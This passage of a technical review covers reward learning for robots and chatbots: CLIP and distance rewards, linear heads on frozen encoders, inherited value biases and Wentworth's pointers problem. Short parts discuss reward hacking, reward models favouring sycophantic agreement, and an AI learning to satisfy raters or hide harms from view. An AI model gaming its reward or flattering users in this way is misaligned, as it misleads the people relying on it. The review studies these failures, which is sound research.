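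Using fewer than 150 rankings mattered less than one might expect. The success rate was about 65% with 100 rankings, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. A model that predicted the reward directly from the preferences improved only slightly with 300 rankings. According to Tian and colleagues, it relied partly on irrelevant areas of the picture, such as the background. But real people are less consistent than a simulated user, which ranks every triplet by one fixed formula.

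### Twenty rankings from a real user

A follow-up, *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), used a real robot arm and rankings from a real user. The researchers first trained a policy on 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks, performed in various ways. The policy could do the tasks, but often in ways the user disliked, such as putting a gripper finger inside a cup, touching the tines of a fork or crushing a bag of crisps.

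For each task, the user provided 20 rankings of the robot's videos, and the researchers trained RAPL on these rankings. They then used RAPL's reward to produce 200 artificial rankings and adjusted the policy to make the preferred movements more likely. The user judged the result in 15 new arrangements of the objects. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot behaved as the user wanted.

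| Source of the rankings used to adjust the policy | Cup | Fork | Crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward prediction, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cycle-consistency encoder | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
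| Encoder trained to fill in masked images | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

On average, RAPL did about as well as a reward trained on 100 human rankings. This saves useful time, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. One trial changes a score by almost 0.07, so differences of 0.1 mean little. The cycle-consistency encoder came close to RAPL on the crisps task, perhaps because successful demonstrations happened to favour the right grip, but it did much worse on the other two tasks.

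### Demonstrations of mixed quality

Cycle-consistency relies on every video showing the same stages in the same order. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, tested XIRL on videos that break this assumption. They added random actions to policies that could do the sweeping task, producing videos with zero to three blocks in the zone. They trained rewards on videos of three agents and used those rewards to train the medium stick.

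When all the demonstrations were successful, agents trained on XIRL's reward again did better than those trained on the true reward. But when the demonstrations also included failures, the agent could not get even one block close to the zone. The goal embedding did not cause this failure, because the researchers computed it from known successful states. They suggest that the loss matched the last frames of failed videos to those of successful ones, which gave failures a high reward. The predicted reward did rise sharply at the end of one failed attempt.

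Adding information about video quality recovered much of the lost performance. One method sorted the videos into 18 groups by quality and applied cycle-consistency only within each group, which would require a person to rate about 600 videos. A second method learned a reward directly from 5,000 comparisons between pairs of videos and did slightly better than the first, though its agents tended to push as many blocks as they could at once and not return for the rest. Neither method matched XIRL trained only on successful demonstrations.

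A version of RAPL's triplet method did poorly in the same test, despite having more training data. Mattson and colleagues replaced optimal transport with ordinary distance and used videos of mixed quality from several agents. Either change could explain the result, so RAPL's success may depend on how it measures distance as well as on the preferences.

Mattson and colleagues also compared each reward with the true one on 400 new videos. XIRL trained on mixed videos ordered 75% of pairs correctly, and the version with quality groups ordered 71%, yet the reward from the version with quality groups trained far better agents. They point out that a reward can be accurate in most states but wrong in a small region that is critical to the task. A robot that optimises the reward may spend most of its time in that region.

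### CLIP similarity as a reward

A goal does not have to be an image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, described each goal in a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the sentence and its embedding of the current image. If s and g are the two embeddings scaled to length 1, then

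s · g = 1 − ½‖s − g‖²,

so this is also a distance reward and can give features the wrong weight in the same way.

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* trained a simulated humanoid robot on eight poses. One author watched 100 attempts at each pose and counted an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot succeeded in every attempt at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It succeeded in 64% of attempts at putting its hands on its hips, but never succeeded at crossing its arms or standing on one leg.

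Rocamonde and colleagues suggest that standing on one leg may be impossible for this robot because its feet are round. They think the two arm poses failed because CLIP could not distinguish them well enough from ordinary standing, which looks similar. The success rates don't show whether the arms' position was absent from CLIP's image embedding or only had too little effect on the similarity. Probing the embedding for arm position could help settle this.

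With the simulation's original colours and camera angle, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The robot's body was the same in all three cases, so the reward also depended on how closely the simulation resembled CLIP's training pictures.

Larger CLIP models gave better rewards. To measure this without training a robot, the researchers had people label images as kneeling or not kneeling, then computed the EPIC distance between the reward and the labels. For a task of this kind, the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two. It is 0 for perfect agreement and about 0.71 for no correlation. The distance fell steadily as CLIP grew, but success at kneeling jumped from 0% with the three smaller models to 100% with the largest, so a modest improvement in the reward can evidently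 determine whether a robot learns the task.

The researchers also tried to reduce variation unrelated to kneeling. They drew a line through the embeddings of "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling", and moved the image's embedding part of the way towards its nearest point on that line. This improved the EPIC distance, especially for smaller models. Moving the embedding all the way was usually worse than moving it part of the way, presumably because one direction does not capture everything that matters about kneeling.

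Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, reduced irrelevant variation in another way, by comparing the image with descriptions of both the intended goal and other goals. They gave a reward of 1 only if the image matched the intended goal sufficiently better than the others. Agents learned to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house, and to open apps on a simulated phone. Rewards from larger CLIP models were again more accurate and trained better agents.

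Goals worded as descriptions, such as "Screenshot of [app] on Android", worked better than goals worded as instructions, such as "Open [app]". This fits the earlier evidence on captions, since people usually caption a picture with what it shows rather than the action that led to it.

Baumli and colleagues found that the true reward rose together with the CLIP reward throughout training. They did not see reward hacking, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true one falls. This is evidence that agents don't always exploit the flaws in such a reward. But the goals were simple to check by eye, and longer training might have changed the result. Rocamonde and colleagues left the effect of stronger optimisation to future work and advised independent monitoring of agents trained this way.

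### The MiniGrid failure

An agent rewarded by CLIP similarity made no progress on three kinds of puzzle in MiniGrid, where a small triangle moves around a grid, picks up keys and opens doors. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested Rocamonde and colleagues' method there, including the second sentence. The researchers suspect that CLIP's weak spatial reasoning and the abstract pictures were responsible. Kamath and colleagues' results on "left of" and "under" make the first explanation plausible, and the effect of realistic colours on the humanoid supports the second.

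The goal sentences may have added to the difficulty. One stated that the agent had moved a ball away from a door, picked up a key, opened the door and reached the goal room. A single image may not show all these events. Two histories that lead to the same image have the same embedding, so the limit described at the start of this section applies however good the encoder is.

The researchers' own method keeps track of the stages. A language model writes a short program that checks the simulator's records and rewards each stage. For one puzzle, the program gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1 for reaching the goal. It subtracts 0.2 if the agent drops the key before opening the door, so the agent can't collect reward by picking it up repeatedly. Agents trained with these programs solved the puzzles. However, the programs could check directly whether the agent was carrying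 a key, while CLIP received only the picture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking the stages.

### Robot reward models in 2026

Robotics researchers have largely moved from rewards based on visual similarity to large models trained on robot data to judge progress (*Dream2Reward*, 2026). Several of these models learn from artificial failures as well as successes. ReWiND, for example, runs part of a successful video backwards so that the robot appears to undo its progress.

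Some researchers still use a pretrained model without further training. *TOPReward* (2026) estimates progress from the probabilities that a multimodal language model assigns to possible words, so it doesn't rely on the model's ability to express progress in text. It also needs no examples of the task.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, instead trained multimodal models to rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5 based on a whole video. They chose this scale after experiments in simulation, where robots learned almost as well from predicted progress as from the true reward, but much less well from predictions of success or failure. Robots also performed better when trained with more accurate rewards, with a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and performance. Mattson and colleagues found no such reliable link, perhaps because they compared very different methods. Lee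 and colleagues compared versions of one model at different stages of training, which are more likely to make similar errors.

Most available robot videos show successes, so Lee and colleagues used them to create examples of failure. They paired a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or cut the video before the robot had finished. They then tested 22 models on 2,831 videos with ratings checked by people. No model did well on every kind of task, but their own two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, came first and fourth. On a real robot, rewards from the larger one produced better policies than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model, although human rewards still worked better.

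These artificial failures train the model to detect which object the robot moved, where the robot put it and whether the robot finished the task. They are less likely to train it to detect spills. If the instruction is only to put the cup on the marked spot, a video in which the robot does so but spills some tea may still get a 5. For the model to give that video a lower score, the training data would need instructions that mention spilling or human ratings that penalise it.

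## Reward models trained on preferences over pretrained representations

A distance reward weights each feature by its scale in the encoder's embedding, but a reward model can learn how much each feature should count. People compare pairs of outcomes, such as two robot videos or two chatbot answers, and the model learns to score the preferred outcome higher. RAPL used such comparisons to reshape an embedding and then measured distance in it. Most reward models instead compute a score directly from the embedding.

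### The Bradley–Terry loss

Suppose someone looks at outcomes a and b and prefers a. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of this choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If a and b have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a is preferred to b is 0.5, and if a's reward is higher by 2, it is 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(a) − r(b)) over all comparisons, where a is the preferred option. Adding 5 to every reward changes neither the probabilities nor the loss, so a reward of 0.8 has no fixed meaning.

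The simplest reward head is linear, r(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is the embedding of outcome s and w is a list of weights. If the encoder is frozen, training can change only w. The difference in reward between outcomes a and b is w · d, where d = φ(a) − φ(b).

In the toy embedding of cups, this head can compensate for a feature that is too small. A full cup and an empty one differ by 0.2 in the second number, so a weight of 10 gives a reward difference of 2. Learning that weight may be slow, however. If the weights start at zero, one step of plain gradient descent produces a reward difference proportional to the square of the difference in the embedding. A cup in the middle and a cup at the left end differ by 10, so when the preference is about fullness, the reward difference grows 2,500 times more slowly at first than when it is for cups further to the left. Rescaling the features beforehand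 removes the delay.

A linear head still can't score the middle of the counter above both ends. Comparisons with one end push the weight in the opposite direction from comparisons with the other, so with equal numbers of each, the best weight is zero and the loss stays at log 2 (0.693). A nonlinear head can do this using the square of the position. Fine-tuning the network's later layers can also make that feature linearly readable.

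Neither kind of head can learn a preference for red cups, because red and blue cups have the same embedding and d is zero. The photograph still shows the colour, so the engineer could retrain or replace the encoder, or take the embedding from an earlier layer that retains colour. If the owner cares whether the milk in the tea has gone off, even a perfect image encoder won't help, and the robot needs another input, such as a smell sensor.

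### A linear head on a frozen vision-language model

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, tested how much a linear head can do with a large frozen network. They used Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, in four sizes from 2 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the model a picture, a prompt and a response, averaged the vectors that one layer produced for the words of the response, and passed the average to the head. For the smallest model, the head has only 2,048 weights.

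The head was trained without human preference labels. Its training data paired captions from the web with altered copies, most of which changed a colour, number, size or spatial word. For example, a red fence might become a blue one. The head learned to score the original caption above the altered copy.

The best layer was 4 layers below the last in the 2-billion-parameter model, 6 below in the 4-billion one, and 12 below in the two largest. In the 4-billion model, using the best layer instead of the last raised accuracy from 57.5% to 63.3% on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences. The researchers chose the layer using this benchmark, so the 5.8-point gain may be overstated. On VL-RewardBench, which they did not use to choose the layer, the gain was 2.1 points overall and 7.4 points on hallucination, meaning claims about things that are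 not in the picture. Like the experiments on rebuilding pictures from DINOv3, this suggests that it is worth checking earlier layers for useful features before replacing an encoder.

With the largest model, the head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, a much older model. But the head does not extract everything the network can use. On a third benchmark, the head scored 59.9%, while the same Qwen3-VL model scored 64.6% when asked to judge the responses in words.

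### How the training pairs set the reward

Two heads on the same frozen network can learn different rewards. Li and colleagues ranked the damaged captions by how much the damage lowered CLIP's match score. Using the 2-billion-parameter model, they trained one head on the quarter with the smallest drops and another on the quarter with the largest, where CLIP could detect the damage. The small-drop head scored 59.7% on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, and the large-drop head scored 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the large-drop head was better at judging hallucinations, by 78.4% to 72.0%, but the small-drop head was better on reasoning, by 63.4% to 56.8%. The reasoning test has only 317 pairs, so that difference is less certain. The 4-billion model showed a similar split, with the large-drop head better at judging hallucinations, by 76.5% to 72.1%.

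The mathematics of the head explains how this can happen. Suppose training also penalises large weights by adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. The total then has a single minimum, and setting its gradient to zero gives

w = (1/λ) E[σ(−w · d) d].

E is the average over the training pairs, and σ(−w · d) is the probability the head gives to the wrong choice. The head's weights are therefore an average of the pairs' difference vectors, in which a pair counts more when this probability is higher. The encoder determines which difference vectors are possible, and the choice of pairs determines which of them are averaged. The optimiser in these experiments does not solve exactly this problem, so the formula explains why the heads can differ but does not predict by how much.

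For example, suppose every training pair compares a full cup in the middle of the counter with an empty one at the right end. The difference vector is always (−10, 0.2), so w points in that direction. The head ranks every training pair correctly, but it has mostly learned to score cups by how far left they are. It would score an empty cup at the left end far above a full one in the middle, even though the embedding encodes which cup is full.

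Li and colleagues trained a reward head to prefer human captions to the model's own captions of the same pictures. The two kinds of caption differed in length and style as well as accuracy. The head scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected from guessing, and tended to pick the captions with more hallucinations.

The encoder still affects what the reward head learns. Heads trained on the same damaged captions favoured shorter responses with the 2-billion-parameter model and longer ones with the 8-billion-parameter model. As a result, they scored 99.8% and 18.7%, respectively, on a benchmark category where the right answer tends to be shorter.

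The most useful training pairs came from mistakes made by the model the reward was meant to improve. The researchers had Qwen3-VL produce 16 answers or captions for each prompt, checked them automatically, and trained a head on 3,462 pairs of correct and incorrect ones. When this head picked the best of 16 captions, the share mentioning an absent object was 5.1 percentage points lower than for the model's default captions. But the head scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 66.9% for the head trained on damaged captions. The training labels and the final measurement used the same kind of object check, so the improvement may not extend to other errors.

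### What unfreezing gains

Li and colleagues also compared damaged captions with curated pairs from RLAIF-V, a dataset of AI-ranked responses. Each run used 15,000 pairs and the 2-billion-parameter model. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the last column excludes the VL-RewardBench examples that overlap with RLAIF-V.

| Training pairs | Trained part | Multimodal RewardBench | Its five main categories | VL-RewardBench |
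|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated | Head | 57.7 | 54.4 | 67.2 |
| Curated | Head and language layers | 68.6 | 61.3 | 72.7 |
| Damaged captions, one word changed | Head | 67.3 | 57.4 | 74.7 |
| Damaged captions, mixed damage | Head | 68.2 | 58.4 | not reported |

With curated pairs, unfreezing the language layers raised overall accuracy by 11 points. A frozen head trained on damaged captions did almost as well, but the overall score includes the category that depends on length. On the five main categories, unfreezing raised accuracy by 7 points, to about 3 points above the best frozen head. The damaged captions also contained more than twice as much text as the curated responses, so the comparison is not quite even.

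The vision encoder stayed frozen in every run, so the 11-point gain came from better use of the information it already provided. These experiments cannot show whether retraining the encoder would recover anything it had lost.

### What fine-tuning can damage

Fine-tuning can also make a reward model worse at checking what a picture shows. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that score how attractive a generated picture is and how well it fits its prompt. One of them, HPSv3, is a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B fine-tuned on over a million human preferences.

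To test visual reasoning separately from taste, the researchers gave each model one picture with a correct and an incorrect description. The original Qwen model's score for each description was its probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the picture fitted it. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Model | Human preferences | Average of eight visual tests | Swapped words | Spatial relations | Counting |
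|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.1 | 68.2 | 71.9 | 48.9 | 57.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 70.5 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 76.5 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 62.7 |

The spatial relations scores come from What'sUp, and the counting column shows results from one of two counting tests. HPSv3 gained about 10 points on human preferences and lost about 13 on the visual tests compared with its starting point.

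In a smaller Qwen model, limiting how far the weights could move, training only the last four layers, and averaging the new weights with the old ones did little or nothing to prevent the loss of visual reasoning. Training the probability of "yes" directly preserved most of that reasoning, but accuracy on preferences was 2 points lower than with a separate reward head.

Su and colleagues describe the lost ability as forgotten, but their tests measure only the final score. When they trained only the last four layers, the earlier layers did not change, so at least in that case the information must still have been available inside the network, and the retrained layers and head did not use it. Probing the earlier layers of HPSv3 could show whether the same is true of that model.

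Ordinary pairs have one prompt and two pictures, so a model can often find the preferred picture by its sharpness or style. To remedy this, the researchers added about 37,000 pairs with one picture and two descriptions, which made up 24% of the training data. If the reward is the sum of a part that depends only on the picture and a part that depends on how well the picture fits the text, the first part cancels within such a pair, so training on these pairs can lower the loss only by improving the second part.

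The resulting model predicted 66.3% of human preferences, close to HPSv3, and did much better on the visual tests. When it picked the best of 50 outputs from the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell, 78.1% of its picks satisfied demanding prompts about objects, counts and positions, compared with 75.7% for the next-best reward model.

### A robot reward model with a frozen vision encoder

Many recent reward models fine-tune some parts of a network and freeze others. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for robots from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. They froze its vision encoder, fine-tuned the rest, and added a linear layer that outputs a score at each step.

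The people comparing the robot's videos could name their own criteria. For a robot serving toast, they used 41 different labels, including speed, hygiene and damage to the toast. A single overall preference is hard to give when one robot picks up the toast with its fingers and another uses the spatula but drops it. With separate criteria, a person can prefer the second robot for hygiene and the first for getting the toast onto the plate. The reward model receives the criterion's name as text, and a single Bradley–Terry loss trains it on all the criteria.

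The researchers then trained robots to score well on several criteria at once. These robots succeeded in an average of 75% of trials across four real tasks, compared with 34% when people gave overall preferences instead, even though the researchers collected about as many judgements for most tasks. On the toast task, the rates were 70% and 10%. Each single-task rate comes from only 20 trials, but chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

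Naming a criterion doesn't guarantee that the reward model can detect it. The model received images of only 128 by 128 pixels, and usually only every twentieth frame. Shrinking the image or passing it through the frozen vision encoder might erase a fine scratch on a plate. If so, no number of judgements about damage could teach the later layers to detect the scratch. Torne and colleagues did not test which details survived.

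### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model can also start with preferences that nobody deliberately trained into it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models for chatbots, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, both open language models.

The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for every word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. They then looked up the rewards for words from a list psychologists use to study two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships with others.

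The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did, though both groups gave communion words high scores. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words for a Gemma-based model, and 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for a Llama-based model. The difference between the groups reversed when the researchers asked for the worst thing ever.

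Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words before anyone turned them into reward models, and so did the versions released before any chat training. To compare the two families across the whole vocabulary, Christian and colleagues treated the difference between two language models' log probabilities as a reward. If a developer fine-tunes a model with probabilities p to maximise a reward, with the usual penalty for moving too far from the original, the new probabilities q are proportional to p multiplied by an exponential of the reward. Within one prompt, log q − log p is therefore higher for answers the reward favours. This difference can be huge for fragments that both models give almost no probability, so the researchers multiplied it by the average of p and q.

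A reward that made Gemma behave like Llama would favour "Freedom" over "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap was generally wider for larger models.

### How far preference data reduces the gap

Existing reward models differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models narrowed until about a third of the way through training, then levelled off and never closed. In runs on a second dataset with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the gap, but removing most of it seemed to require about 100,000 comparisons or more.

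That number may not carry over to other models or values. A reward model based on Qwen favoured communion even more than the one based on Gemma, and its gap from the other two remained after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons. That team's training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to produce text, and it may have preserved the base model's preferences too. All these measurements rely mainly on one-word answers, which are very unlike what people usually ask of a chatbot.

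Unlike an erased feature, an inherited bias can be changed with preference data. Both kinds of reward model gave "love" and "freedom" different scores, so neither had lost the distinction between them. During training, the Gemma-based model's reward for "choice" rose and its reward for "neighbors" fell, while the Llama-based model's reward for "families" rose. More comparisons about agency and communion can therefore correct this bias, but a developer has to know it is there to collect the right ones.

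### Biases that resist a linear correction

Some biases are simple enough to remove from a reward model after training. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five language reward models, including the best on a public ranking. The models gave confident answers higher scores, even when those answers were wrong. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Scores also depended on an answer's length and its position in a list. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, probably because their developers had overcorrected.

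To remove a bias, the researchers averaged the embeddings of answers with the unwanted property and subtracted the average for answers without it. They scaled the difference to length 1 to get a direction p, then replaced every embedding h with h − (p · h)p, which has no component along p. If the reward head is linear, replacing its weights w with w − (w · p)p has the same effect, so the correction can be made in the head without changing the encoder.

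This reduced all three biases, though the position bias fell clearly in only some of the models. When the models chose among 64 answers to a new prompt, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. Applying all the corrections together lowered accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

The same method did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that the reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to favour agreement when the user was right.

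These models had ranked the correct answer first before the user made a suggestion, so they had the information. But agreement seems to overlap in the embedding with signals the reward needs. Separating the two would probably require fine-tuning and different training pairs, such as ones in which the user is wrong and only one answer politely disagrees.

The reward also correlated with how typical an answer's wording was of particular language models. The correlation averaged only about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues expect this bias to be hard to remove too, because style and content are difficult to separate.

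### The pointers problem

Every remedy so far assumes that people's comparisons express what they value. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argues that comparisons often can't do this, because people value latent variables, which they infer rather than directly observe. For example, someone who wants a stranger to be happy would not be satisfied if the stranger merely looked happy.

A person assigns value u(z) to the latent variables z in their own model of the world, but can see only o. When comparing two pictures, they can only compare estimates, E[u(z) | o]. Even with unlimited comparisons and an encoder that preserves every pixel, a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn the estimate and not u itself. The error bound for distance rewards instead concerned information lost between the picture and the embedding.

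Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but otherwise does not notice the genocide. The AI may conclude that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't solve the problem, because people can't foresee all the consequences of those actions. Observing people's choices also leaves gaps. For example, someone may care about people whose lives they will never affect, but none of their choices would reveal it.

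Better sensors could show the AI more of the world, but it would still need to know which part of its own model corresponds to what the person cares about. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. Sometimes no part of the model corresponds. If a person wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, an accurate model of the world has no variable for the ghosts' happiness. Using the person's own model instead would give the value a meaning but could make the AI's predictions wrong.

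An encoder trained by self-supervision can fail in a more ordinary way, by leaving out something people care about. A robot's world model might represent the position of every cup and plate but have no variable for whether a guest feels hurried. A reward head can only use what the model represents. At best, it would reward something visible that correlates with the guest's comfort, such as how slowly the robot moves, and that correlation could stop holding once the robot optimises for it.

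### Whether good predictors learn human concepts

Wentworth is more hopeful in another essay, *Alignment By Default* (2020), arguing that any system that predicts the world well will learn many of the concepts people use. The main example is a tree. Its species and size have predictable effects on things far away, but the exact positions of its molecules have almost none. A system with limited memory therefore does best to keep a summary much like the human concept of a tree. Wentworth calls such a summary a natural abstraction.

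The essay's evidence is that several kinds of neural network, trained without labels for trees, have a single neuron or a simple direction that responds to trees. Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would represent human values in a similarly simple way. If they did, a reward learner could pick out that representation using fairly rough feedback.

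Picking out the representation of human values is the harder step. Wentworth put the chance of success at 10% to 20% even if the representation exists, and at about 10% for the whole approach. The feedback has to be good enough to point towards human values, but not so detailed that the system does better by modelling the process that produced the feedback. A good predictor of people would also have concepts for what people say they value and for what raters tend to approve of. Those concepts may fit the labels better than the concept of human values does, in which case training a reward head on the labels would favour them.

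The argument is also stronger for features that help to predict many other things. Pendharkar's random bit, which the JEPA encoder lost, predicted nothing else in the images. A hairline crack or a small spill may likewise matter a great deal to a person but do little to improve predictions. Such failures in small encoders show that a system can do well at its training objective without learning a concept that someone needs. They do not refute a claim about much more capable systems, since a crack does help to predict when a tile will break.

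Comparisons with human similarity judgements partly support the hopeful view. As described earlier, a linear transform was enough to bring existing encoders much closer to people's choices, but those choices concerned kinds of object rather than values.

Systems that share a concept may weight it differently. Llama and Gemma both represent love and freedom well enough to use the words sensibly, but the reward models built on them ranked the two concepts differently. Even if larger models converge on the same concepts, people would still have to specify how much each one should count.
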